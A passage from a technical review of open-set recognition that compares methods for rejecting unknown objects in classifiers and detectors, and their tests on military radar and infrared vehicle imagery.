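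The proof multiplies an input by a larger and larger number. The result eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each logit changes at a constant rate. These rates almost always differ between categories, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the top softmax probability approaches 1. With two categories, for example, a logit gap of 0.5 gives the higher one a probability of 0.62, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.99. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but it only means that the input must be multiplied by a larger number before the top probability gets as close to 1.

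Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot go infinitely far in any direction. The theorem also covers only networks that use ReLU and similar functions, while many newer networks use smoother ones. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the result does not automatically extend to these newer networks, but reports that the output of one of them, which uses a function called GELU, also kept growing far from the training data.

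The 2018 paper's experiments are more relevant to object recognition. Hein and colleagues trained one classifier on ten categories of small photographs. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of those categories, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, 0.76 on photographs from a dataset with 100 other categories and 0.83 on random noise. A second classifier, trained on handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on greyscale photographs.

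The digit classifier became less confident as the images became less like digits, but the photograph classifier was more confident about noise than about unfamiliar photographs. A classifier can therefore be confident about an image that looks little like its training images. Neither classifier had a background category, so both had to assign every image to a listed class. A detector can discard a region as background, so it often misses very unfamiliar objects instead of misnaming them.

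### What three detectors did with unknown objects

Montoya and colleagues measured both errors in their FindMeIfYouCan benchmark, using three detector designs: Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv8. They tested one version of each trained on the 20 everyday categories of the Pascal VOC dataset, and another trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. The test images came from COCO and Open Images, two general collections of photographs.

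The benchmark revises an older one that was supposed to contain no listed objects. Montoya and colleagues found people in 106 of its images and dining tables in 142, both of which are on the Pascal VOC list. They removed such images, added others and checked the results by hand. The new benchmark has 2,082 images of near unknowns, 2,117 of far unknowns and 3,568 in a third group called "farther". The near and far groups test the detectors trained on everyday categories, while the farther group tests the driving detectors, whose training images differ more from the test images.

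In the older benchmark, the Faster R-CNN driving detector drew no box on 59% of the Open Images photographs and 45% of the COCO ones. The Faster R-CNN detector with everyday categories drew no box on 27% of the Open Images photographs and 36% of the COCO ones.

Montoya and colleagues then added a range of rejection scores to the detectors, setting each threshold to keep 95% of the detections of listed objects. On average, the detectors found and marked as unknown about 14% of near unknowns. In the farther group, they found and marked about 3% with scores that use the network's outputs, alone or combined with its internal activity, and about 9% with scores that use only its internal activity.

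Unknown recall plus the open-set error rate is the share of unknown objects that got any box. The detector ignored the rest. The table shows the ignored share, calculated from the published results for the simplest rejection score, the top softmax probability.

| Unknown objects | Faster R-CNN: no box | YOLOv8: no box | RT-DETR: no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, COCO | 56% | 57% | 76% |
| Near, Open Images | 66% | 66% | 69% |
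| Far, COCO | 80% | 76% | 93% |
| Far, Open Images | 87% | 83% | 84% |
| Farther, COCO | 95% | 94% | 73% |
| Farther, Open Images | 96% | 95% | 83% |

All three detectors ignored most of the unknown objects in every group. Without a rejection score, every object they boxed would get a listed name, so Faster R-CNN would misname about 44% of the near unknowns from COCO, 20% of the far ones and 5% of the farther ones.

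The comparison between near and far objects is cleaner because the same detectors were tested on both. The detectors tested on the farther group had different training images and categories, so distance may not be the only reason for that group's results. RT-DETR's results need particular caution because Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO, where many of the "unknown" categories have labels. This earlier training might explain why RT-DETR boxed more of the farther objects than the other two detectors did, but not why it boxed fewer of the near and far objects from COCO.

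Vehicles in drone video are often seen from above, partly hidden, and smaller than the objects in these everyday photographs, and radar images differ from both. The percentages therefore cannot predict how often a military detector would ignore a harvester or an unfamiliar gun. The contrast between near and far unknowns is more likely to hold for military detectors, because it follows from how detectors learn.

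### Why resemblance changes the error

A detector learns to respond to features that listed objects share and background lacks. A zebra has the outline, legs and head of a horse, so a detector trained on horses gives it a high score for "horse" and a low one for background. The detector therefore keeps the box around the zebra and labels it "horse". A far unknown, which looks much less like any listed object, has fewer of these features. Its scores for all listed categories may be low, and the detector has been trained to treat such regions as background.

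Results for individual categories in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* fit this explanation. The standard detector was trained to detect dogs, cats, horses and cows, but not bears. It still boxed bears with an average recall of 78.6%, compared with 0.4% for carrots and ties. The test scored each box by adding up its scores for the listed categories. A bear could therefore score highly only by resembling something on the list, and in ordinary use the detector would have labelled it as one of the listed categories.

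Montoya and colleagues count carrots as near unknowns because they are associated with dining tables, which are on the list. But carrots do not look like tables, and the standard detector found almost none of them. Visual similarity therefore probably matters more than a connection in meaning. If so, a tank detector would be more likely to mistake a tracked excavator for a tank than to mistake a fuel drum for one, even if fuel drums often stand near tanks.

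Near unknowns are usually harder in image classification, where a model labels a whole picture and the only question is whether it will notice something unfamiliar. A detector has to find the object first, and resemblance to a listed category helps with that. Montoya and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason their detectors found near unknowns more often, but they did not test it separately.

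### Why AUROC can look good when most objects are missing

In an extreme example from the farther group, the Faster R-CNN driving detector had an AUROC of 0.977 on Open Images, using one score based on internal activity, but drew no box around 96% of the labelled unknown objects. It marked 3.4% as unknown and misnamed 0.6%.

With a different rejection score, the Faster R-CNN detector with everyday categories had a lower AUROC, 0.874, on near unknowns from COCO. But it found and marked 26.1% of them as unknown, more than seven times the share in the other result. Someone comparing the two by AUROC alone would prefer the result in which the detector missed almost all the unknowns.

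The boxes used to calculate AUROC may not contain the unknown objects. In one photograph that Montoya and colleagues reproduce, a detector for driving scenes missed the camels and reported a car that was not there. A rejection score that flags the false car improves AUROC, although the camels remain undetected. In the Open Images test with an AUROC of 0.977, only 16.5% of the boxes marked as unknown matched a labelled unknown object. Some of the others may have contained real objects that nobody had labelled, since people do not always agree on what counts as an object.

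AUROC still carries some information about unknown objects. Across all the detectors and rejection scores, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with unknown recall and the open-set error rate (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value). Neither correlated with the share of "unknown" boxes that matched a labelled unknown object.

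## Methods for rejecting unknown objects

Most rejection methods calculate a score for how familiar an object looks and reject anything on the wrong side of a threshold. Some scores use only the classifier's logits, while others compare an image's features with those of the training images. Some methods change how the classifier is trained. Researchers developed most of these methods on everyday photographs.

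### Open-space risk

The formal definition of the problem comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They treat each image as a point in a space of features, which are numbers that describe the image. A recognition function f divides this space: f(x) is 1 where the software answers "tank" and 0 everywhere else. Open-set recognition means finding the function that minimises

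R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

R_E, the empirical risk, measures errors on labelled training examples, such as missed tanks and trucks called tanks. R_O, the open-space risk, is the risk of giving a listed name to regions far from any training example. The constant λ sets how heavily the training errors count. One way to measure open-space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here O is the open space, far from any tank example, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the tank examples. The result is the share of the region the classifier labels "tank" that lies far from any tank example.

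Suppose the space is a flat map, S is a circle of radius 10, and all the tank examples fall inside a circle of radius 1. If a classifier divides S in half with a straight line and labels everything on one side a tank, the labeled area is about 157. Only about 3 of that lies near the examples, so the open-space risk is 98%. If the classifier uses the label only within a circle of radius 2 around the examples, the risk is 75%, and at a radius of 1.2 it is 31%. But a tighter circle excludes more real tanks that differ slightly from the examples, which is why the definition balances two risks.

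The straight line corresponds to a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier when Scheirer and colleagues wrote. It separates tanks from the other training examples, but the "tank" region extends indefinitely on its own side. The researchers added a second boundary and applied the label only between the two.

They also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories / (test categories + target categories))

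Openness is 1 − √(6/30), or 55%, for a detector that learned three categories and must recognise those three in footage containing 27 kinds of object. The measure only counts categories, so it gives the same result whether the 24 unlisted kinds are tracked vehicles or furniture, though the tracked vehicles would probably be harder to reject.

The definition does not specify how to measure distance or which features to use. Raw pixel distance is a poor choice, because two pictures of the same tank can differ in almost every pixel. Later methods mostly use values computed inside a trained network as features.

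### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, max p_k. The software rejects an image if this score falls below a threshold. The method needs only a trained classifier. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline for later methods.

A network's top probability can help detect unknown objects even when it is misleading as a measure of confidence. In "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks", a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 0.91. The top probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. For typeset characters, which look more like handwritten digits than noise does, the AUROC was 0.85.

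Softmax can also make a familiar object look unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier gives a real bulldozer logits of 4.0 for "bulldozer", 4.0 for "ground grader" and 0 for "truck". The first two categories get probabilities of about 0.50 each, so a threshold of 0.60 would reject the bulldozer. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the highest logit, max z_k, instead of the highest probability. Here the highest logit is 4.0, and it would still be 4.0 if the logit for "ground grader" were lower.

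Using the highest logit instead of softmax made little difference with ten categories of small photographs, where average AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.902. With 365 kinds of scene, it rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the test closest to near unknowns, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, and FPR95 was 88% with softmax and 89% with the highest logit.

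The highest logit also suits classifiers that score each category separately, as RetinaNet does. Hendrycks and colleagues tested such a classifier on COCO photographs and got an AUROC of 0.90. Applying softmax to its logits lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

A third score, energy, uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

Softmax divides by this same sum. Familiar images tend to have lower energy, so the software rejects an image whose energy is too high. The table shows the three scores for the two sets of logits from the earlier softmax example and for a third set with equal logits.

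| Logits for tank, truck, artillery | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.93 | 4.0 | −4.08 |
| 1.0, −2.0, −2.5 | 0.93 | 1.0 | −1.08 |
| 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.33 | 3.0 | −4.10 |

The first two rows have the same softmax score, but the highest logit and energy both reflect the weaker evidence in the second. These two scores differ in the third row because energy adds up support from every category. An object that looks moderately like all three categories therefore gets about the same energy as a clear tank, although it has the lowest softmax score in the table.

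*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* derives the relation between the three:

log(max p_k) = E(x) + max z_k

The sum of the energy and the highest logit is −4.08 + 4.0 in the first row and −1.08 + 1.0 in the second, so it is −0.08 in both. When every logit falls by 3, the energy rises by 3 and the highest logit falls by 3, so their sum stays the same.

In the paper's test on ten categories of small photographs, using the energy score instead of softmax reduced the average FPR95 over six outside collections from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number collections. The benefit of energy over softmax therefore depends on the unknown objects and the threshold.

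### Distances between features

A network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of features, from which the final layer calculates the logits. Two images can have similar logits but different features. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the features to measure how far an image lies from each listed category.

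Their method first runs all the training images through the network and averages the features for each category c, giving a mean μ_c. It then calculates a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features vary around these means, and which all categories share. For a new image with features h(x), the score is

M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance from an object to the nearest category. The distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a difference of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 1 in the second. An object whose nearest category is tanks is therefore suspicious if it differs from them in a way that tanks seldom differ from one another.

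The method needs the labelled training images and access to the network's hidden layers, but no retraining. Using the same covariance for all categories helps with rare ones, because their few examples only have to be enough to estimate a mean.

Lee and colleagues tested the distance score on a network trained on ten categories of small photographs, with house numbers as the unknowns. At a threshold that kept 95% of the known images, softmax rejected 32% of the house numbers and the basic distance score rejected 55%. Two additions to the distance score raised its rejection rate to 96%. One slightly changes each image's pixels to improve its score before measuring the distance, which tends to improve the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones. The other combines distances from several layers of the network.

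Earlier layers often separated the datasets better than the last layer. Differences in image style may explain part of this, but they would not help to reject a harvester that appears in the same drone video as the tanks.

Nearest-neighbour methods store the features of the training images and reject a new image if it is too far from its k-th closest stored neighbour. Because they do not use category means, they can suit a category with several distinct appearances, such as tanks seen from the side and from above, where the mean may resemble neither view. They require storing and searching the features of many training images.

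A related method, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around a new image with how crowded it is around the image's neighbours. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it with 20 neighbours on COCO photographs and got an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.90 for the highest logit. Using more information about the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a better score.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduces OpenMax, which is designed to limit open-space risk in a deep network. OpenMax replaces the softmax step with one that includes an "unknown" output and calculates that output's score from distances.

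The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly. For each category, the software averages their logits and measures how far each image's logits lie from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest per category. The fitted curve gives the probability that a distance d is too large for the category:

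F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/s)^κ)

The parameter τ sets where the curve starts, s sets its width, and κ sets its shape. The probability is zero below τ.

For a new image, the software measures the distance from its logits to the average logits of each top-ranked category (the main experiments used ten). It reduces each of those categories' logits in proportion to F, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked categories, and moves the amount removed to "unknown". It then applies softmax to the revised logits and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the top probability is too low.

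Suppose a classifier gives a harvester logits of 4.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.5 for artillery, while real tanks typically get a higher "tank" logit and different logits for the other two classes. If the software reduces the "tank" logit by 70% and leaves the others unchanged, "tank" falls to 1.2 and the 2.8 removed goes to "unknown". The probabilities are then 0.68 for unknown, 0.14 for tank, 0.11 for truck and 0.07 for artillery, so the software rejects the harvester. If the logits were close enough to those of real tanks that the reduction was only 10%, "tank" would have a probability of 0.86.

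Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax bounds open-space risk, which thresholding softmax does not, using the fact that F rises with distance. However, this distance is measured between logits, so an unknown object whose logits resemble a tank's counts as close to the tank examples even if it looks nothing like a tank to a person.

OpenMax's developers tested it on a network trained on 1,000 categories, using 50,000 images of listed categories, 15,000 of unlisted ones and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images to get confident answers from a network, although people see nothing recognisable in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold (about 4.3 percentage points). It did especially well on the fooling images but often failed on unlisted categories that were close variants of listed ones, such as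 another type of shark.

Fitting OpenMax's curve to more than 20 distances rejected more unknown images, but also more images of listed classes. Bendale and Boult recommend choosing the settings with a sample of unknown images, so OpenMax does not rely only on known data.

### Training on other objects

The methods so far leave the network's weights alone. Another approach gives the network examples of objects outside its label set during training. In Outlier Exposure, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, training pushes the softmax probabilities for these outliers towards equality. With K listed categories, the extra penalty for each outlier is

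−(1/K) Σ log p_k

If a training harvester gets the probabilities 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03 from the earlier example, the penalty is 2.24. The penalty is lowest, at 1.10, when all three probabilities are one third. The harvester's top probability is then low enough for a softmax threshold to reject it.

A version for the energy score sets two limits instead. Training penalises known images with energy above the lower limit and outliers with energy below the upper one. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* compared the two versions on ten categories of small photographs, taking outliers from a large web collection after removing images that overlapped with those categories. Average FPR95 was 33% for energy without outlier training, 8.5% with Outlier Exposure and 3.3% with the energy version.

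These large gains carried over to test collections not used in training. But the outliers must cover the kinds of object the system will meet. In *HOpenCls*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a separate outlier collection may not match the real unknowns, and that people must check it for objects from the listed categories. They work with hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. In one dataset with nine types of land cover, a closed-set classifier labelled red-roofed buildings as bare soil or meadow.

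Their alternative is to train on unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will work. Such images contain a mixture of known and unknown material:

P_wild = π P_known + (1 − π) P_unknown

Here π is the share of known material in the unlabelled data. The method trains one extra classifier for each category to separate its labelled examples from the unlabelled data, and rejects a pixel if none of these classifiers accepts it. The known material in the unlabelled data would normally disrupt this training, much as unlabelled tanks do when a detector treats them as background. The method therefore reduces the influence of all the unlabelled data, then restores it for the examples that seem unknown. On one difficult dataset, it improved the F1 score for unknown material by 38.91% over the strongest competitor. Unlabelled drone footage could in principle serve the same purpose, since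 it would contain local tractors and harvesters.

A developer can also put outliers into an added "unknown" category. The network then calculates a logit for it, z_0, like any other:

p_unknown = exp(z_0) / (exp(z_0) + Σ exp(z_k))

A garbage category trained on examples of other objects is easy to build and works for objects like those examples. Giving ground graders their own category had a similar effect in Pritt's work. However, the network learns only a boundary between the added examples and the listed categories, so it can still label inputs far from any real tank as "tank". According to *Learning and the Unknown*, neither a garbage category nor rejecting uncertain inputs is sufficient.

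### What the threshold fixes

Every score needs a threshold, which developers usually set using only known objects. They score labelled tanks, trucks and artillery that they did not use in training, and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them as known.

Setting the threshold from a sample of listed objects fixes the share of listed objects that the software wrongly rejects, as long as objects in the field resemble those in the sample. The share of unknown objects that the software accepts can still vary, because the calculation includes no unknown objects. In the energy test without outlier training, a threshold that kept 95% of known photographs accepted 8% of images from one outside collection and 53% of those from another, although the network and the threshold rule were the same.

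FPR95 does not determine what share of "unknown" marks will be correct. Suppose a day's video produces 1,000 boxes around listed objects and 50 around unknown ones, and FPR95 is 40%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of listed objects, the software also accepts 40% of unknown ones. It therefore marks 80 objects as "unknown", but 50 of them are listed objects such as tanks, trucks and artillery.

*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular variant that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known example. The software then accepts every example in the sample, but if one blurred tank scored 0.35, it would also accept every harvester that scored higher.

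One method adds random noise to the network's weights, measures how much the predictions change, and passes the result to further classifiers. It beat OpenMax and four other methods on most measures, but the tests used three non-image datasets. Without the further classifiers, known and unknown examples still overlapped when their categories were similar. The researchers chose the threshold for rejecting an example as unknown using data that included unknown examples. Such examples would not be available for an enemy vehicle that nobody has seen before.

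### Finding boxes for unknown objects

A detector can apply any of these scores to an object only if it has drawn a box around it. Several methods therefore change how the detector learns what an object is. OW-DETR selects boxes that match no labeled object but produce strong activity in the network, and trains the detector to call them unknown. CAT and Hyp-OW also use these automatic labels, known as pseudo-labels, but have different rules for choosing the boxes. PROB instead models how the features of objects are distributed, regardless of category, and uses this to estimate whether a box contains an object.

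Zhang and colleagues took a cheaper approach with NAN-SPOT, the small added program described earlier. One of its inputs is the Negative-Aware Norm, a measure from image classification. For a list of features z, it is

NAN(z) = Σ|z_i| / (number of features above zero)

The absolute values in the feature lists (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 1, −2, −2) both add up to 8. Dividing this sum by the number of active (positive) features gives a norm of 2 for the first list, which has four, and 4 for the second, which has two. High norms tended to indicate objects, including those outside the label set, but they also appeared on small fragments and along image edges.

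NAN-SPOT gives each box an object score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. If the detector's confidence in a listed class is high, the box keeps that class's name. If the confidence is low but the object score is high, the software labels the box "unknown". It treats all other boxes as background. The software can therefore report an unlisted object even when the confidence is too low for an ordinary detector to show it.

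Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on COCO-Open, the set of photographs they had used to compare confidence scores.

| Method | Unknown recall | Open-set errors | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 | 476 |
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 | 323 |
| Hyp-OW | 37.5% | 881 | 142 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 | 140 |
| NAN-SPOT | 39.2% | 308 | 0.02 |

The error counts can exceed the 1,853 unknown objects because several boxes can cover one object. Recall here is average recall, as in the Mask R-CNN test. NAN-SPOT's training time excludes the time spent training the detector it builds on, which already existed.

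The program's main advantage is that it misnamed far fewer unknown objects than Hyp-OW or PROB. It found only slightly more of them, and on an older version of the photographs Hyp-OW had slightly higher recall. Removing the norm lowered unknown recall on COCO-Open modestly, from 39.2% to 37.4%. The labelled unknown objects in the training images may matter more, and Zhang and colleagues used about 100 more such images to choose the confidence threshold. A military developer could label harvesters and tractors in the same way, but would still have to rely on the program to generalise to new equipment.

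### Deciding once for each object

Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes around one object. If the software classifies each box separately, it may label a harvester a tank in one box and unknown in another. Removing duplicate boxes does not reliably resolve the conflict. *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with OCSI-Net, which makes one decision for each group of boxes.

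It groups boxes that overlap by at least 60%, cuts out the area they cover and passes it to DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. A small added layer turns the resulting features into logits for the listed categories. The software rescales these logits so that very large values do not dominate, then calculates

r = log Σ exp(z_k)

The score r is the energy score with its sign reversed. If r is below a threshold, the software removes the listed names from the group and keeps any "unknown" boxes. Otherwise, it removes the "unknown" boxes. OCSI-Net also trains the detector with extra weight on boxes that only partly overlap an object, where small shifts are most likely to change the answer.

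Tang and colleagues tested it on animals, vehicles, bird species and traffic signs. The unknowns in each test belonged to the same broad group as the listed categories, for example unlisted vehicles for a detector trained on other vehicles. Most were therefore probably near unknowns. The overall measure, H, is the harmonic mean of average precision on listed and unlisted objects:

H = 2 × AP_known × AP_unknown / (AP_known + AP_unknown)

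A method needs good results on both to get a high H. Among the competing methods, ORE (2021) combines an energy score with training that groups features by category, VOS (2022) creates artificial outliers, and OpenDet (2022) learns a separate probability for "unknown". Faster R-CNN and FCOS are ordinary detectors adapted to output "unknown".

| Method | Listed vehicles, AP | Unlisted vehicles, AP | Mean H, all four tests |
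|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 33.7 | 0.3 | 13.1 |
| VOS | 40.9 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| FCOS | 30.7 | 18.7 | 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.9 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| OpenDet | 38.7 | 14.4 | 27.3 |
| OCSI-Net | 42.5 | 19.8 | 34.1 |

The adapted ordinary detectors beat ORE and VOS, even though both were designed specifically for unknown objects. OpenDet led the older methods overall but did worse than Faster R-CNN on vehicles. Tang and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from published work instead of rerunning every method, so small differences deserve little weight.

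OCSI-Net's gain was largest on birds, where average precision for unlisted species rose from 27.0 with OpenDet to 40.5. On vehicles, OCSI-Net improved on FCOS by only about one point. Even the best method was less than half as good on unlisted vehicles as on listed ones.

Part of the improvement may come from DINOv3, whose training images could include the categories treated as unknown. Tang and colleagues checked this by substituting other image models. With ResNet-50, an older and weaker model, average precision for unlisted birds was about 36, still well above OpenDet's 27.0. Grouping the boxes therefore seems to help even without DINOv3, though ResNet-50 may also have been trained on similar images.

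The grouping can also cause errors in crowded scenes, where the software may put a harvester and a nearby truck in one group and make one decision for both. If the combined evidence favours a listed category, the software deletes a correct "unknown" box around the harvester. OCSI-Net also runs a second image model on every group, which adds computing time.

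## Tests of rejection on military sensor data

Researchers have tried rejection on radar, infrared, satellite and radio data. In most tests, they remove a few vehicle types from a labelled collection, train a classifier on the rest, and check whether it rejects the removed types. They report AUROCs above 0.9 for several of these tests. But the removed types usually come from the same collection as the types used for training, so both were recorded with the same sensor and often on the same ground.

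### Confusers in radar images

Radar researchers worked on this problem before deep learning became common. They use the term "confuser" for a non-target vehicle that software could mistake for a target. Many of their test images come from MSTAR, the radar collection from the 1990s. Shaya (2026) writes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that a 1998 paper by Timothy Ross and colleagues described MSTAR's standard experiments. In the basic experiment, the software learns from images taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal and is tested on images taken at 15°. Ross and Mossing (1999) reported that the MSTAR programme had gained a better understanding of independence in evaluation. Independence matters for rejection because a confuser counts as unknown only if the developers have not used it to adjust the software.

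Researchers have also used the public MSTAR images to test confuser rejection. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) cites one such test, in which Casasent and Nehemiah examined whether a correlation filter, a pre-neural-network method of matching images, could reject confusers.

*A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection* (Ross, Bryant and Zelnio, 2005) compares two ways of using such matches. The first, used by many recognition systems, is to model only the target and report it whenever an image matches closely enough. The second is to model confusers as well and consider how closely the image matches every model. If a tank and a harvester both match the tank model with a score of 0.70, no threshold on that score can separate them. But if the harvester also matches a harvester model at 0.85, while the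 tank matches it at only 0.40, the second score can separate them. Someone still has to know in advance which confusers to model, as with Pritt's extra category for ground graders.

### OpenMax with radar data

Research on confusers then moved to deep networks. *Open set SAR target classification* (Zelnio and Pavy, 2019) combined a neural network with a variant of the support vector machine to reject vehicles that were not in the training data. Later work applied OpenMax, which compares an image's logits with the average logits of each category.

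In *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* (2022), Giusti, Ghio and colleagues trained a small network on 630 radar images of eight vehicle types: three tanks, two armoured troop carriers, a truck, a tracked cargo carrier and an anti-aircraft gun. The test set had 434 images of those eight types and 104 of two unknown types, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. These two are near unknowns because they are tracked and armoured, like several of the known vehicles.

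Two worked examples show OpenMax applied to real radar images. In the first, the image's highest logit was 20.95, for the M2, an American infantry fighting vehicle. Softmax would have given the M2 label a probability of about 0.99. But the image's logits lay about 20 units from the M2 average, farther than those of almost all the M2 training images. OpenMax cut the M2 logit to nearly zero, raised the score for "unknown" to 39.9, and rejected the image. In the second, the image's logits lay only 5.5 units from the average for the BTR-70, a troop carrier, and OpenMax accepted the image as a BTR-70.

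Giusti and colleagues also identified two ways OpenMax can fail. OpenMax moves part of each logit it changes to the score for "unknown", so a negative logit lowers that score. In the BTR-70 image, OpenMax changed the logit for the M60 tank from −17.27 to −15.11, which lowered the "unknown" score by about 2.2. Large negative logits can therefore lead OpenMax to accept an unknown vehicle. In networks that produce no negative logits, the amounts moved to "unknown" can add up to so much that OpenMax rejects a listed vehicle. Developers can limit both errors by choosing how many logits OpenMax may change, but Giusti and colleagues point out that a good choice requires prior knowledge of the problem. Their own version shifts the logits so that none is negative and accounts for how similar the listed categories are to one another.

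The dataset is limited to one vehicle of each type, identified by serial number, and no scoring method can fix this. The training and test images of the T-72 therefore show the same tank. A second T-72 with different fuel drums or damage might lie farther from the average, and OpenMax could reject it.

OpenMax also works on range profiles, a simpler, one-dimensional kind of radar data that records how strongly a target reflects radar at each distance along its length. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applied OpenMax to profiles contaminated by several kinds of jamming at once. It identified 96.3% of known targets correctly, accepted 99.75% of them as known, and had an AUROC of 0.905.

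If the AUROC and the acceptance rate come from the same score, a threshold that accepts 99.75% of known targets must also accept at least 9% of unknown ones, because a lower share would require a higher AUROC. The true share could be much larger.

### Visible and thermal images

The US Army has released footage of ground vehicles in visible light and in mid-wave infrared, which shows heat. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, used eight vehicle types from this footage: a pickup, a sport utility vehicle, four armoured fighting vehicles, an anti-aircraft gun and a self-propelled howitzer. They randomly chose five types as known, treated the other three as unknown, and repeated the experiment with three different choices.

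The method gives each known category its own yes-or-no classifier. The main classifier first picks the closest listed name, for example "T-72". The software then checks only the T-72 classifier's score and rejects the object if that score is below 0.9. During training, each image serves as a positive example for its own category's classifier and as a negative example for only the most easily confused of the others. Training all the others on every image would bias them towards rejecting objects.

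The table compares the method with rejection by the highest softmax probability. The figures are average AUROCs.

| Distance to vehicle | Visible: softmax | Visible: yes-or-no classifiers | Thermal: softmax | Thermal: yes-or-no classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| 2,000 m | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| 3,000 m | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| All three combined | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.920 | 0.929 |

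Rejection was worse at 3,000 metres than at 1,000 with both methods and both sensors. Safaei and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of distant targets, which makes it hard for the network to learn the features of even the known vehicles. Results at 3,000 metres also varied between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09, several times the difference between the two methods. Some of that variation probably depends on which three vehicles were unknown.

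The new method's advantage almost disappeared when the images from all distances were combined, perhaps because softmax benefited more from the extra training images. More training images helped in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), which trained classifiers on small numbers of radar images of seven MSTAR vehicles. Detection of held-out MSTAR vehicles improved significantly as the number of training images grew, while detection of less similar unknowns stayed about the same. Collecting more images of the listed vehicles may therefore be a practical way to improve rejection of unknown objects that resemble them.

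Safaei and colleagues also measured accuracy with six possible answers: the five known types and "unknown". On the combined visible images, their method scored 86.3%, compared with 81.6% for OpenMax and 81.1% for softmax. This figure combines accuracy on known and unknown vehicles, so classifiers with different weaknesses can get the same score. If every type had the same number of test images, a classifier could reach 86.3% by getting 95% of known vehicles and 72% of unknown ones right, or 81% of known and 95% of unknown. The first classifier would misname more than a quarter of the unknown vehicles, while the second would fail to identify almost a fifth of the known ones.

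### Changing which vehicles are unknown

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) reported the two abilities separately. They used the mid-wave infrared images of 11 object types from the same Army collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

SCOUR leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, trained on the same known vehicles, that produces a familiarity score for each category. The software adjusts each score for what is normal in that category, multiplies it by the classifier's probability for that category, and rejects the image if the highest result is below a threshold. Training requires no examples of unknown objects.

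The experiment used three different ways of dividing the vehicles. "Good Classifier" in the table is an ordinary classifier with an improved training procedure. It rejects images based on their highest softmax probability. Openness is calculated with Scheirer and colleagues' formula and rises with the share of test categories missing from training.

| Known vehicles | Unknown vehicles | Openness | SCOUR: accuracy on known | SCOUR: AUROC | Good Classifier: AUROC |
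|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed types | Pickup, SUV, T-72, anti-aircraft gun | 12% | 82.9% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 16% | 69.9% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 21% | 78.7% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

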